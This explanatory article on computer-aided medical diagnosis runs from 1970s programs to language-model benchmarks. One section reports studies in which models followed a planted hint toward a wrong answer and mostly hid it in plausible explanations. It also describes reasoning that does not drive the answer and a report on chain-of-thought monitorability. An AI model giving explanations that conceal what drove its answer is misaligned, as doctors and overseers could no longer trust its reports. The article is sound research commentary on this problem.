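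The symptom checkers of the 2010s were websites and apps that asked patients questions and gave them a list of possible causes, advice on how soon to seek care, or both. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes. The correct diagnosis came first in 34% of evaluations and appeared among the first 20 in 58%. The advice on urgency was right 57% of the time, including 80% of the emergencies but only 33% of the cases that needed no medical care. Most of the mistakes were therefore overcautious and would send people to a doctor unnecessarily. In the other 20% of emergencies, the advice understated the urgency, an error called *under-triage*.

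In a later comparison on the same vignettes, by Semigran and colleagues in 2016, doctors put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time. The symptoms came from written cases, so the programs' 34% does not measure how they perform when a worried patient leaves something out or misunderstands a question.

### Missing knowledge, scoring and data entry

In the first Leeds trial, the program failed in 25 of 304 patients, for roughly three reasons. Eight patients had diseases outside its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, which it could never diagnose because their prior probability was in effect zero. In two, the clinicians could not agree on what to enter, and the program gave no diagnosis. In the remaining 15, the disease was on the list and the data had been entered, but the program ranked another disease first. The scoring rule can have caused only these 15 errors, and some of them may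 have occurred because the patients' symptoms were misleading.

Missing knowledge was a much larger problem for programs that covered more of medicine. Miller and colleagues excluded more than half of the cases they considered because of it. Adding diseases does not fully solve the problem, since each new disease also competes with the correct diagnosis. Hasman reports that attempts to extend the Leeds program to conditions such as gynaecological disorders failed.

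INTERNIST-1 made wrong attributions partly because its scoring procedure crossed off findings too readily. A better procedure would not have been enough, because the program also lacked the knowledge that low potassium comes before the confusion and not after it. Both INTERNIST-1 and the Leeds program also double counted related findings, which is more clearly a fault of scoring. Double counting favours the most common explanation for a group of findings, as Miller and colleagues recognised. INTERNIST-1's scores also took no account of how dangerous a disease was. Import measures how much a finding needs explaining, so a must-not-miss diagnosis had no advantage over a harmless one with the same score.

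A program cannot use a finding that the doctor did not look for, and the same software can become less accurate when data entry changes. Isabel found the correct diagnosis in 11 fewer of its 50 cases when the way of entering them changed. The Leeds method's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when its users changed from registrars in one hospital to junior doctors in eight, though a different mix of patients and new reference data also contributed.

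### Why the programs left routine care

MYCIN never entered routine care, despite its results. It ran on a large shared computer, and a doctor had to type in everything about the patient. A session with INTERNIST-1 took 30 to 90 minutes. The desktop version of the Leeds program took five minutes, but Hasman points out that a doctor may see 15 to 20 such patients a day, which adds up to 75 to 100 minutes. In the eight-centre study, research assistants ran the program for 2,298 of the patients, and doctors ran it for 3,451. Hospitals without project funding would not have had those assistants. Of the doctors who answered a survey afterwards, 94% wanted the system to be more widely available, but 30% said it took too much time when they were busy.

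Doctors also had to feel they needed help. Hasman describes a study in which residents treating fractures in an emergency department rated their confidence before consulting a computer protocol. They were more than 90% confident in their diagnosis and treatment, but fewer than 60% of their diagnoses were right. A doctor that sure has no reason to spend five minutes typing. This is a serious weakness in any program that doctors must choose to consult, because a doctor who has anchored on a diagnosis or closed the case too soon doesn't feel any doubt.

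Hasman concluded that such programs would spread only as part of a system that already stored the patient's data. The HELP system at the Latter Day Saints hospital in Salt Lake City worked this way. It took the findings from the hospital's information system, so doctors did not have to enter them again.

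## How does a language model reach a diagnosis?

The early programs needed a doctor to enter findings one by one, usually in a fixed vocabulary, whereas a language model accepts the case as the doctor wrote it. But it contains no disease profiles or table of likelihoods that someone could open and correct. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and whatever it learns about diseases is spread over billions of numerical settings. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

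### One piece of text at a time

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. When a doctor enters a case and asks for a differential diagnosis, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It produces a ranked list in the same way, generating a number, then the name of a disease, then the next number and name. This procedure doesn't require calculating a posterior probability for each disease and sorting the results.

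The disease listed first is therefore one whose name was a likely continuation of the text at that point. Doctors sometimes list the most likely disease first and sometimes the most dangerous, and the training text contains both kinds of list. Unless the request specifies an order, a reader can't be sure which order the model's list follows.

Building a diagnosis's name token by token can also change the ranking. Suppose that for the patient with chest pain the first token is "pulmonary" with a probability of 0.40 and "muscle" with 0.30. "Muscle" always leads to "strain", but "pulmonary" leads to "embolism" 60% of the time and to "oedema" 40% of the time. The full names have probabilities of 0.30 for muscle strain, 0.24 for pulmonary embolism and 0.16 for pulmonary oedema. Software that always picks the most likely next token writes "pulmonary embolism" first, although "muscle strain" is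 more likely as a full name.

Synonyms cause a similar problem because the model splits the probability of one diagnosis among terms such as "muscle strain", "pulled muscle" and "chest wall pain". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list this among the reasons a model's token probabilities are a poor guide to its confidence in an answer. Another reason they list is that training on human ratings distorts these probabilities.

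### Frequency in text as a prior

De Dombal's team in Leeds took its priors from patients' records, whereas a language model in effect gets its priors from text. The probability it gives a disease name after a case description depends on how often people write about the disease and how closely the case resembles their descriptions of it. These two factors combine much as the prior and the likelihood do in Bayes' rule.

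How often people write about a disease is a usable guide to how common it is when the two roughly agree, as they probably do for pneumonia and a very rare lung disease. The guide fails when writers are selective. Journals publish case reports because the cases are unusual, exam questions favour diseases that students must not miss, and hardly anyone writes about pulled muscles.

After the clear X-ray, the patient with chest pain had a 56% probability of strain, 10% of pneumonia and 34% of embolism. Suppose that, for each patient with the disease, people write about embolism three times as often as about the other two. A model that had learned its priors from this text would give strain 33%, pneumonia 6% and embolism 61%. The 61% is too high, although putting embolism first may suit a doctor who wants to rule out the most dangerous possibility. For a dangerous disease that few people write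 about, the model's probability would be too low.

The evidence for this is indirect. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues warn in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* that a term's frequency and the model's familiarity with it can affect how predictable a diagnosis is to the model. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models made more false statements about rare conditions, which get little coverage in the training text.

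### What the model has already written

Each new token depends on the case description and everything the model has written so far. If the model first writes "most likely pneumonia", it is then continuing a text in which someone has diagnosed pneumonia. Such texts usually go on to list the evidence for pneumonia and recommend antibiotics. Unlike INTERNIST-1, a language model can write that its first answer was wrong, but such corrections are less common in most medical writing.

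The order of the request matters for the same reason. If a doctor asks for the diagnosis first, the reasons the model writes afterwards cannot have contributed to it. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes context for the next. For example, it can write that the X-ray is clear and that this counts against pneumonia, then predict a diagnosis from text that includes both remarks. If it misreads the X-ray, that error also becomes context for the diagnosis.

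The software can also pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same case can produce different answers on different runs. If ten runs give embolism six times, strain three times and pneumonia once, the counts rank the three diagnoses. But they measure only how often the model gave each answer to one wording of the case.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) put 150 medical exam questions to six models ten times each. On average, 73% to 96% of a model's answers to the same question agreed, depending on the model. They then tested the effect of wording, which repetition does not measure, by having GPT-4o-mini, one of the six, reword every question three times without changing its clinical content. The models kept their original answer for 49% to 90% of the rewordings. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw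 and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini's answer fitted DiGeorge syndrome, in which a piece of chromosome 22 is missing. After one of the three rewordings, it switched to a missing piece of chromosome 5.

### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model's written answer does not show whether the model had anything like a diagnosis before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked directly for such a diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in 2024.

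A single unit inside a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The team therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They labelled the features by reading the text that activated them, then traced how they influenced one another on a particular prompt. Because the substitute may work differently from the original model, they also suppressed those features in the original and observed how its output changed.

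In the main medical example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom to ask about, the model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure. The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features that respond to the condition were active before the model answered. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause this pain, were active at the same time.

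When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for the disease's other symptoms also became inactive. The model's most likely question changed to whether the patient had lost her appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The case description was the same, so the representation of preeclampsia must have helped produce the original question. Both questions were about a symptom of the leading diagnosis at the time. INTERNIST-1 chose its questions in a similar way when one disease was moderately ahead.

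The three further cases are less clear-cut. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model suggested asking about a stiff neck, through features for bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, though meningitis was not especially likely. For a student with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, features for meningitis led to a question about a rash. For a man with swollen ankles who had been short of breath for a month, the symptoms activated features for heart failure, yet the model suggested asking about chest pain. It did so partly through features for a blocked heart artery, which received little input from any symptom in the case. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether this choice reflected how well chest pain distinguishes the two diseases or the danger of a blocked artery.

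The experiment is good evidence that a language model can hold a diagnosis it has not written down and act on it, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues chose textbook cases with one clear leading diagnosis, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published examples are successes, and even in these, the tracing captures only a small part of what the model does. The researchers studied one model, which newer models have long since surpassed, and they warn against trusting models on medical questions without an expert.

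### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

If a model can represent a diagnosis internally before it writes a word, the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it reflects the process behind the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be medically sound, and a wrong diagnosis can come with well-argued reasoning.

One way to test faithfulness is to remove a stated reason and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to give up to five reasons and quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. In a similar test by Bolla and colleagues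 on their six models, removing a concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

A sound reasoner could also do badly on this test. Suppose a doctor thinks embolism and strain equally likely at first, and then learns of three independent findings that each favour embolism by 3 to 1. The odds of embolism become 27 to 1. Removing any one finding would lower them to 9 to 1, and the diagnosis would stay the same. The test would therefore count all three findings as unused, even though each was a real reason for the diagnosis.

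Some of Bolla and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Removing a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and it had less effect when a model had answered consistently across the ten runs. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach easy answers by a shortcut and add a plausible story afterwards. Another possibility is that easy questions contain more evidence than a model needs to answer them.

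Across all pairs of models, the two gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. Redundant evidence doesn't explain this result.

Afolabi and colleagues' second test avoids the problem because the researchers supplied the cause themselves. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. As Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge, models trained to follow instructions may well defer to such a line. Their automatic search for mentions of the hint could also have missed subtle ones. Even so, a doctor reading most of these explanations would have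 found medical arguments for the wrong answer and no sign of the hint.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of 14 models. The researchers edited exam questions by reversing a finding, changing "mild" to "severe" or altering the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of these edits, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, one question asked for a drug to prevent acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug.

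A model that gives the same answer after a question is edited is often not wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. More worrying, the model's reasoning described the original patient rather than the one in the edited question.

Xu and colleagues also deleted, shuffled and altered steps in the reasoning and had the models continue from the damaged version. Accuracy typically changed by about zero. The models still had the question, so they could have worked out the answer again from it. But they also did about as well when they answered with no written reasoning. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what drove the answer.

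The 72.9% comes from 11 open models, nearly all with 7 to 9 billion adjustable settings, which is small by current standards. The team saved only the answers from the three commercial models. All three studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model can recognise an answer without building a differential diagnosis, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after initial training, and models with certain design changes, are better at reasoning without writing down the steps.

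A doctor can still check the model's stated reasons. They can find out whether the X-ray was clear, and whether that counts against pneumonia, without knowing how the model reached its answer. But sound reasons are not evidence that the model considered everything in the chart, or that it would give a different answer if the chart changed.

### Stated confidence

A model can attach a percentage to each diagnosis if the user asks. Checking the calibration of these percentages takes many cases. In an invented example, a model diagnoses 100 patients and states one of three levels of confidence each time.

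| Stated confidence | Patients | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of patients, is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 points. Researchers call this the *expected calibration error*. The model is well calibrated when its stated confidence is low and overconfident when it is high. A doctor who ordered no further tests whenever the model stated 90% would expect 4 wrong diagnoses among those 40 patients but would get 12. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If the model stated 62% for every patient, its calibration error would be zero, but the percentages would not help the doctor choose which diagnoses to double-check.

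Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in one answer from uncertainty across all possible answers. A model might give muscle strain 56% and embolism 34%, or strain 56% and 22 other diseases 2% each. Its confidence in strain is the same in both cases, but only the first list clearly suggests a particular scan.

The probability a model gives for a diagnosis also depends on whether the user asks the model for it or estimates it from repeated runs. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model correctly repeated the 70% when asked, but it did not generate "heads" with that probability. Similarly, a model that states a 70% probability of embolism might name embolism in nearly all repeated runs, or in half of them.

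Evidence on medical questions suggests that language models are overconfident. One study cited by Hu and colleagues found that leading models produced false or unsupported content in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks and expressed high confidence even then. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stated confidence exceeded accuracy in every model the original study tested. Neither result covers the percentages in a ranked list of diagnoses, so a doctor can't use either to work out how far to discount a stated 90%.

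Hu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Training that rewards answers the same way makes calibration worse.

In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found another possible source of confident mistakes. Features that lead the model to decline a question were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he had not written. When the team suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They did not test this with diseases. If the same mechanism applies, the model would be most likely to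 make a confident mistake about a disease whose name is familiar but whose details it learned poorly.

### Scoring a diagnosis by conditional perplexity

Instead of asking a model how sure it is, Hirosawa and colleagues (writing in September 2026) proposed calculating how predictable a diagnosis is from the case description. The measure is *conditional perplexity*. For a case c and a diagnosis d made up of N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is:

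PPL(d | c) = exp( −(1/N) × [log P(x₁ | c) + log P(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log P(x_N | c, x₁, …, x_{N−1})] )

A lower perplexity means a more predictable diagnosis. If a name has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the whole name has a probability of 0.04 and a perplexity of 5. A one-token name with the same probability has a perplexity of 25. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it favours long names whose later words are easy to predict from the first, and it does not rank diseases in the same order as their probabilities.

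Hirosawa and colleagues took 392 published case reports, cut each one off before the diagnosis and added the words "The final diagnosis is". They then used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to measure the perplexity of diagnoses from ten-item lists that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for the same cases in 2023. Doctors had already marked which diagnoses were correct. The median perplexity was 43 for the correct diagnoses and 133 for the wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

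That signal remained after adjustment for the length of the diagnosis's name and for words the name shared with the case description, but it does not rank a list well. When a list contained the correct diagnosis, that diagnosis scored better than the average wrong one about 90% of the time, but better than the best-scoring wrong one only about a quarter of the time. GPT-4's lists contained the correct diagnosis in 340 cases. GPT-4 had put it first in 214 of them (63%), whereas sorting the same lists by perplexity would have put it first in 82 (24%).

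A larger scoring model, or one trained on medical text, might do better. The test may have made the method look better than it is, because authors write case reports after they know the diagnosis and can leave hints in the wording. Qwen may also have seen some of the reports in training. On the other hand, some of the diagnoses counted as wrong were reasonable alternatives that a doctor would want on the list.

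The score also doesn't isolate the support that comes from the case, because a common diagnosis can be predictable after almost any case description. To isolate that support, researchers would have to compare the score with how predictable the same name is without the case, or after the description of a different patient. Hirosawa and colleagues suggest both comparisons for future work.

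## How accurate are language models at diagnosis?

Language models now name the correct disease in most difficult written cases, far more often than generalist doctors given the same cases. The models are less reliable at listing everything else the patient might have. Most of the evidence comes from three 2026 studies, two in *Science* and one in *JAMA Network Open*. The studies gave the models different amounts of information and scored the answers by different rules, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

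### Published hospital cases

The first study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's o1 models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. The study first appeared as a preprint, and *Science* published a revised version in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman".

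The main test used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same source as INTERNIST-1's test cases. In each case, an expert works through a real patient's history, examination and test results before the article gives the diagnosis. The researchers took every case from 2021 to September 2024 that had a section on the differential diagnosis and asked o1-preview for its own list. Two internists scored each list from 0, if it contained nothing close to the correct diagnosis, to 5, if it contained the exact diagnosis. The internists agreed on 120 of the 143 lists and settled the others by discussion.

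A language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of 143 cases (top-1 accuracy) and included it somewhere on its list in 78.3% (top-k accuracy), according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Counting near misses raises the second figure to 97.9%. In about 38 cases, the model listed the correct diagnosis but ranked another above it.

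An earlier study had tested GPT-4 on 70 of the cases. GPT-4's lists included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 72.9% of those cases, compared with 88.6% for o1-preview. INTERNIST-1 had scored 58% on cases that its developers chose to fit its knowledge.

The model also chose which tests it would order next. The internists judged its choice correct in 87.5% of the cases they could score and helpful in another 11%. The model chose after reading a full case write-up, though, which is much easier than deciding what to order for a patient who has just arrived.

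### Dangerous diseases and probabilities

Brodeur and colleagues then used 20 teaching cases that release information in four stages, which gave 80 answers. They scored how well each answer presented its reasoning, on a ten-point scale that medical educators use for doctors' notes. The model got full marks on 78 answers, compared with 47 for GPT-4, 28 for senior doctors and 16 for residents. A high score doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced the diagnosis.

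For 18 of these cases, doctors had already agreed on a list of must-not-miss diagnoses. Using only the information from the first stage, o1-preview's median list included 92% of them (the middle half of lists ranged from 62% to 100%). This was not significantly better than GPT-4, the senior doctors or the residents. Only a large difference would have shown up in 18 cases, but o1-preview had no clear lead in naming these diagnoses, despite its wide lead in written reasoning.

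o1-preview estimated probabilities about as well as GPT-4. In five primary care cases, the model estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. Researchers compared its answers with reference values from the scientific literature and with the estimates of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It improved on GPT-4 only in the case of a stress test for blocked heart arteries, where its estimates were closer to the reference range than those of GPT-4 or the clinicians.

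The largest gap between o1-preview and doctors appeared in five cases about what to do next for a patient, such as which antibiotic to give. The model's median score was 89% in the published paper, against 34% for doctors with conventional resources. Another test used six diagnostic cases, never made public, from the 1994 comparison of QMR, DXplain and two other programs. The model scored 97% and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In both tests the doctors' scores came from earlier experiments, including the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors using it.

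### Seventy-six emergency patients

Written cases are composed by someone who already knows the diagnosis. To avoid this, the researchers used the actual records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They cut off each record at three points: triage on arrival, the first assessment by a doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two senior doctors each wrote a differential diagnosis. Two other senior doctors marked the lists without knowing who or what had written them. In the preprint, when asked to guess the source, both markers answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

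At triage, o1's list contained the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of patients (51), compared with 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the two doctors' lists. The model and both doctors improved as the record grew, and the gap narrowed. In the preprint, which had 79 patients, the figures at admission were 79.7% for the model and 75.9% and 68.4% for the doctors.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* quotes Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, as having expected that the experiment "wouldn't work that well". It's the strongest part of the study because nobody had tidied the records for teaching. It is also small. With 76 patients, the 95% range around 67.1% runs from about 56% to 78%, so its lower end almost reaches the better doctor's score. And that doctor is one of only two. Both worked from the record without meeting the patient, so the experiment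 compares the model with doctors giving a second opinion on paper, and not with the doctors who treated these patients.

Brodeur and colleagues call this test a proof of concept. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent the problem is, what to do immediately and whether the patient can go home. A more accurate list of possible diagnoses may not change any of those decisions.

### Findings only on request

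In all of these evaluations, somebody else had already asked the questions and ordered the tests, so a model could score well without knowing what to look for. To remove that help, Microsoft researchers turned 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases from 2017 to 2025 into interactive exercises called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*).

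Each exercise opens with two or three sentences about a patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or program can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but can commit only once.

A second language model, the *gatekeeper*, has the whole case file, including the diagnosis. It gives out a finding only in response to a specific request, so it refuses a request for "blood work" but gives the result of a named blood test. It does not interpret results or offer hints, and it reports a finding that would settle the diagnosis only when someone requests the exact test that reveals it.

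Many reasonable requests were for tests that the original patient never had. At first the gatekeeper answered "not available", which revealed to the player that the request was off track. The researchers then had it invent realistic results that fit the rest of the case, without marking them as invented. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. Because the invented results fit the case, they are probably also more consistent than real hospital results, some of which are wrong.

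A third model, the judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means roughly that the patient's treatment would have been the same. An answer of "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining, can therefore pass even if the published diagnosis also names the bacterium. Microsoft's own doctors scored 112 answers to check the judge and disagreed with it on five, four of which they thought it had scored too strictly.

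The benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests, which discourages players from ordering every scan available. A visit costs $300 however many questions the player asks, and each test costs what one large US health system listed for it in 2023. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the total leaves out pain, risk and waiting time.

### The simulated panel

Microsoft's own player is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors in turn:

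- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three most likely diseases with a probability for each, and revises them after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship asks whether a cheaper test would give the same information and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
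- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel has not contradicted itself.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if its certainty is above a set threshold, commits to a diagnosis. The same model writes all five members' contributions, and each becomes context for the next, so they are not independent opinions. The model also writes the probabilities, instead of the software calculating them by Bayes' rule, so they have the weaknesses of stated confidence described earlier.

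*Science* published the study in October 2026 with a newer model, more doctors' results and a second set of cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of the journal's cases, against 36% for generalists who had reference materials. A Russian news report, Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026), gives more of the figures. The table compares these figures with the preprint's.

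| | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model used | o3 | GPT-5 |
| Model alone | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Panel, no spending limit | 81.9% at $4,735 per case | 83.2% at $5,431 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% at $2,396 | 80.9% at $2,241 |
| Doctors without reference materials | 19.9% | 22.3% |
| Doctors with reference materials | not tested | 36.1% |

The table omits the preprint's best-known figure, 85.5%, because it came from running several panels on each case and combining their answers, at $7,184 per case. The 83.2% seems to describe a single panel, so the lower figure doesn't mean the system became worse.

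The panel raises GPT-5's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, or about 13 of the 304 cases. The system is 47 points more accurate than doctors with references, and GPT-5 alone is 43 points more accurate than those doctors. Letting doctors use textbooks and the internet raised their accuracy by 14 points, about three times as much as the panel added to GPT-5.

With o3, the panel's gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but its savings were. Used alone, o3 spent $7,850 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across all the models in the preprint was 11 points. The panel's instructions seem to supply habits that the best models already have, and the rest of the benefit comes mostly from which tests are ordered.

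Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone settled on a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the bill was $795. The researchers picked this case by hand, so it doesn't show how often the panel does this well.

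The preprint reported that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and 20% cheaper than doctors, but the published study weakens the claim about cost. Without a budget limit, MAI-DxO spent more than the doctors, who averaged $4,725. It was cheaper only with a budget, which lowered its accuracy by a few points. With the tightest budget, it reached 79.6% accuracy at $1,303.

The second set of cases came from 325 patients admitted through emergency departments. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and the doctors 46.8%. The doctors did better than on the journal's cases and the gap shrank to 34 points, which may be because these patients are closer to those seen in ordinary practice. But doctors had found all of them ill enough to admit, and most people who come to an emergency department go home.

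### Right diagnosis, wrong list

*Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (Rao et al., 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 vignettes. The models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed more than 80% of the time when asked for a differential diagnosis.

A final diagnosis is one answer, usually given after the test results have come back. A differential comes earlier and has several right answers, so the marker must decide how to score a list that contains only some of them. The failure rate depends heavily on that decision. Suppose a good list for a patient has five diseases, and a model includes each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the marker gives credit only for a complete list, the model fails 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), although it names 70% of the diseases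 on average. If the marker gives partial credit, or checks only whether the list includes the disease the patient turned out to have, the model scores 70% on average.

The lists fell short of the standard far more often than the final answers did, but a failure rate above 80% does not by itself mean that four in five lists misled the doctor.

Brodeur and colleagues used the most forgiving of these rules for their main result. A list passed if it contained the right disease, even if it omitted every other reasonable possibility, and 78.3% of lists passed. For must-not-miss diagnoses, the median list included 92% of them, but a median below 100% across 18 cases means that at least nine lists left out one or more. If the researchers had required complete lists, o1-preview would have failed at least half of these cases despite its high median. So the same model can name the right disease in most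 cases, as Brodeur and colleagues found, and still fail most of the time when the whole list is graded, as Rao and colleagues found.

The better rule depends on what the doctor wants from the list. For the patient with chest pain, a list with muscle strain at the top and no mention of embolism scores perfectly on top-1 accuracy if the patient turns out to have a strain. But a doctor who relied on that list would have skipped the scan, and the patient would have been safe only by luck. Scores based on the disease the patient actually had don't penalize this omission, because they check only one entry in each list. A complete list matters most before the doctor has ordered any tests, since doctors are unlikely to test for a disease that nobody has thought of.

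Extra entries are also a problem, as the long lists in the 1994 comparison showed. A model could pass any test of completeness by listing 50 diseases. Of the percentages above, only SDBench's accounts for this, because SDBench allows a single answer and charges for tests.

### Selected cases and lone generalists

The journal chose its cases because they were hard or instructive. None of the 304 patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint that will pass by itself, so SDBench can't measure how often a system diagnoses a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

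The omission matters because rare diseases have a much lower prior in a family doctor's surgery, and a change of priors had already made the Leeds program perform worse when it moved to new hospitals. A model that favours unusual diseases would do well on the journal's patients but send many of a family doctor's patients for unnecessary tests. The 325 emergency cases partly address this objection, and Brodeur's 76 patients address a little more of it because the researchers selected them at random. However, neither set is a sample of people who come to a clinic with an everyday complaint such as a cough.

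The doctors in the comparison were also at a disadvantage. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the preprint's 21 doctors, all generalists, had no access to textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 is too few for broad conclusions. Microsoft's researchers had banned internet searches because the answers are online. For the published study they let doctors use reference materials and the internet, and the doctors' score rose to 36.1%, still less than half the system's. The doctors' new score overstates their ability if they could have found the original articles.

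Doctors who can look things up are still not specialists. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams handle cases this difficult in real hospitals. Nori and colleagues agree that a generalist would refer such a patient and that no single doctor could master the whole range. They argue that this breadth is the point, and leave open whether the system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital's whole staff. Antipov notes that the published study still did not test specialists or teams. The system's score of 83%, against 36% for the doctors, supports the claim that it would help a generalist working alone, for instance in a remote clinic. The study did not test whether the system is better than the hospital that originally solved the case.

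The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own its shares, Antipov adds, and no outside group has repeated the test. Brodeur's team is mostly academic, though one member, Eric Horvitz, works at Microsoft and also co-wrote the MAI-DxO preprint.

### Text and memory

Every study gave the models only text, but doctors also look at scans and heart tracings, and they watch and listen to the patient. Arjun Manrai, a senior author with Rodman, makes this point in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, and says that his group is testing models on images and that the results are improving quickly. Rodman, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, answers the criticism that written cases are artificial by saying that the model did well with the "messy real-world data" of the emergency department.

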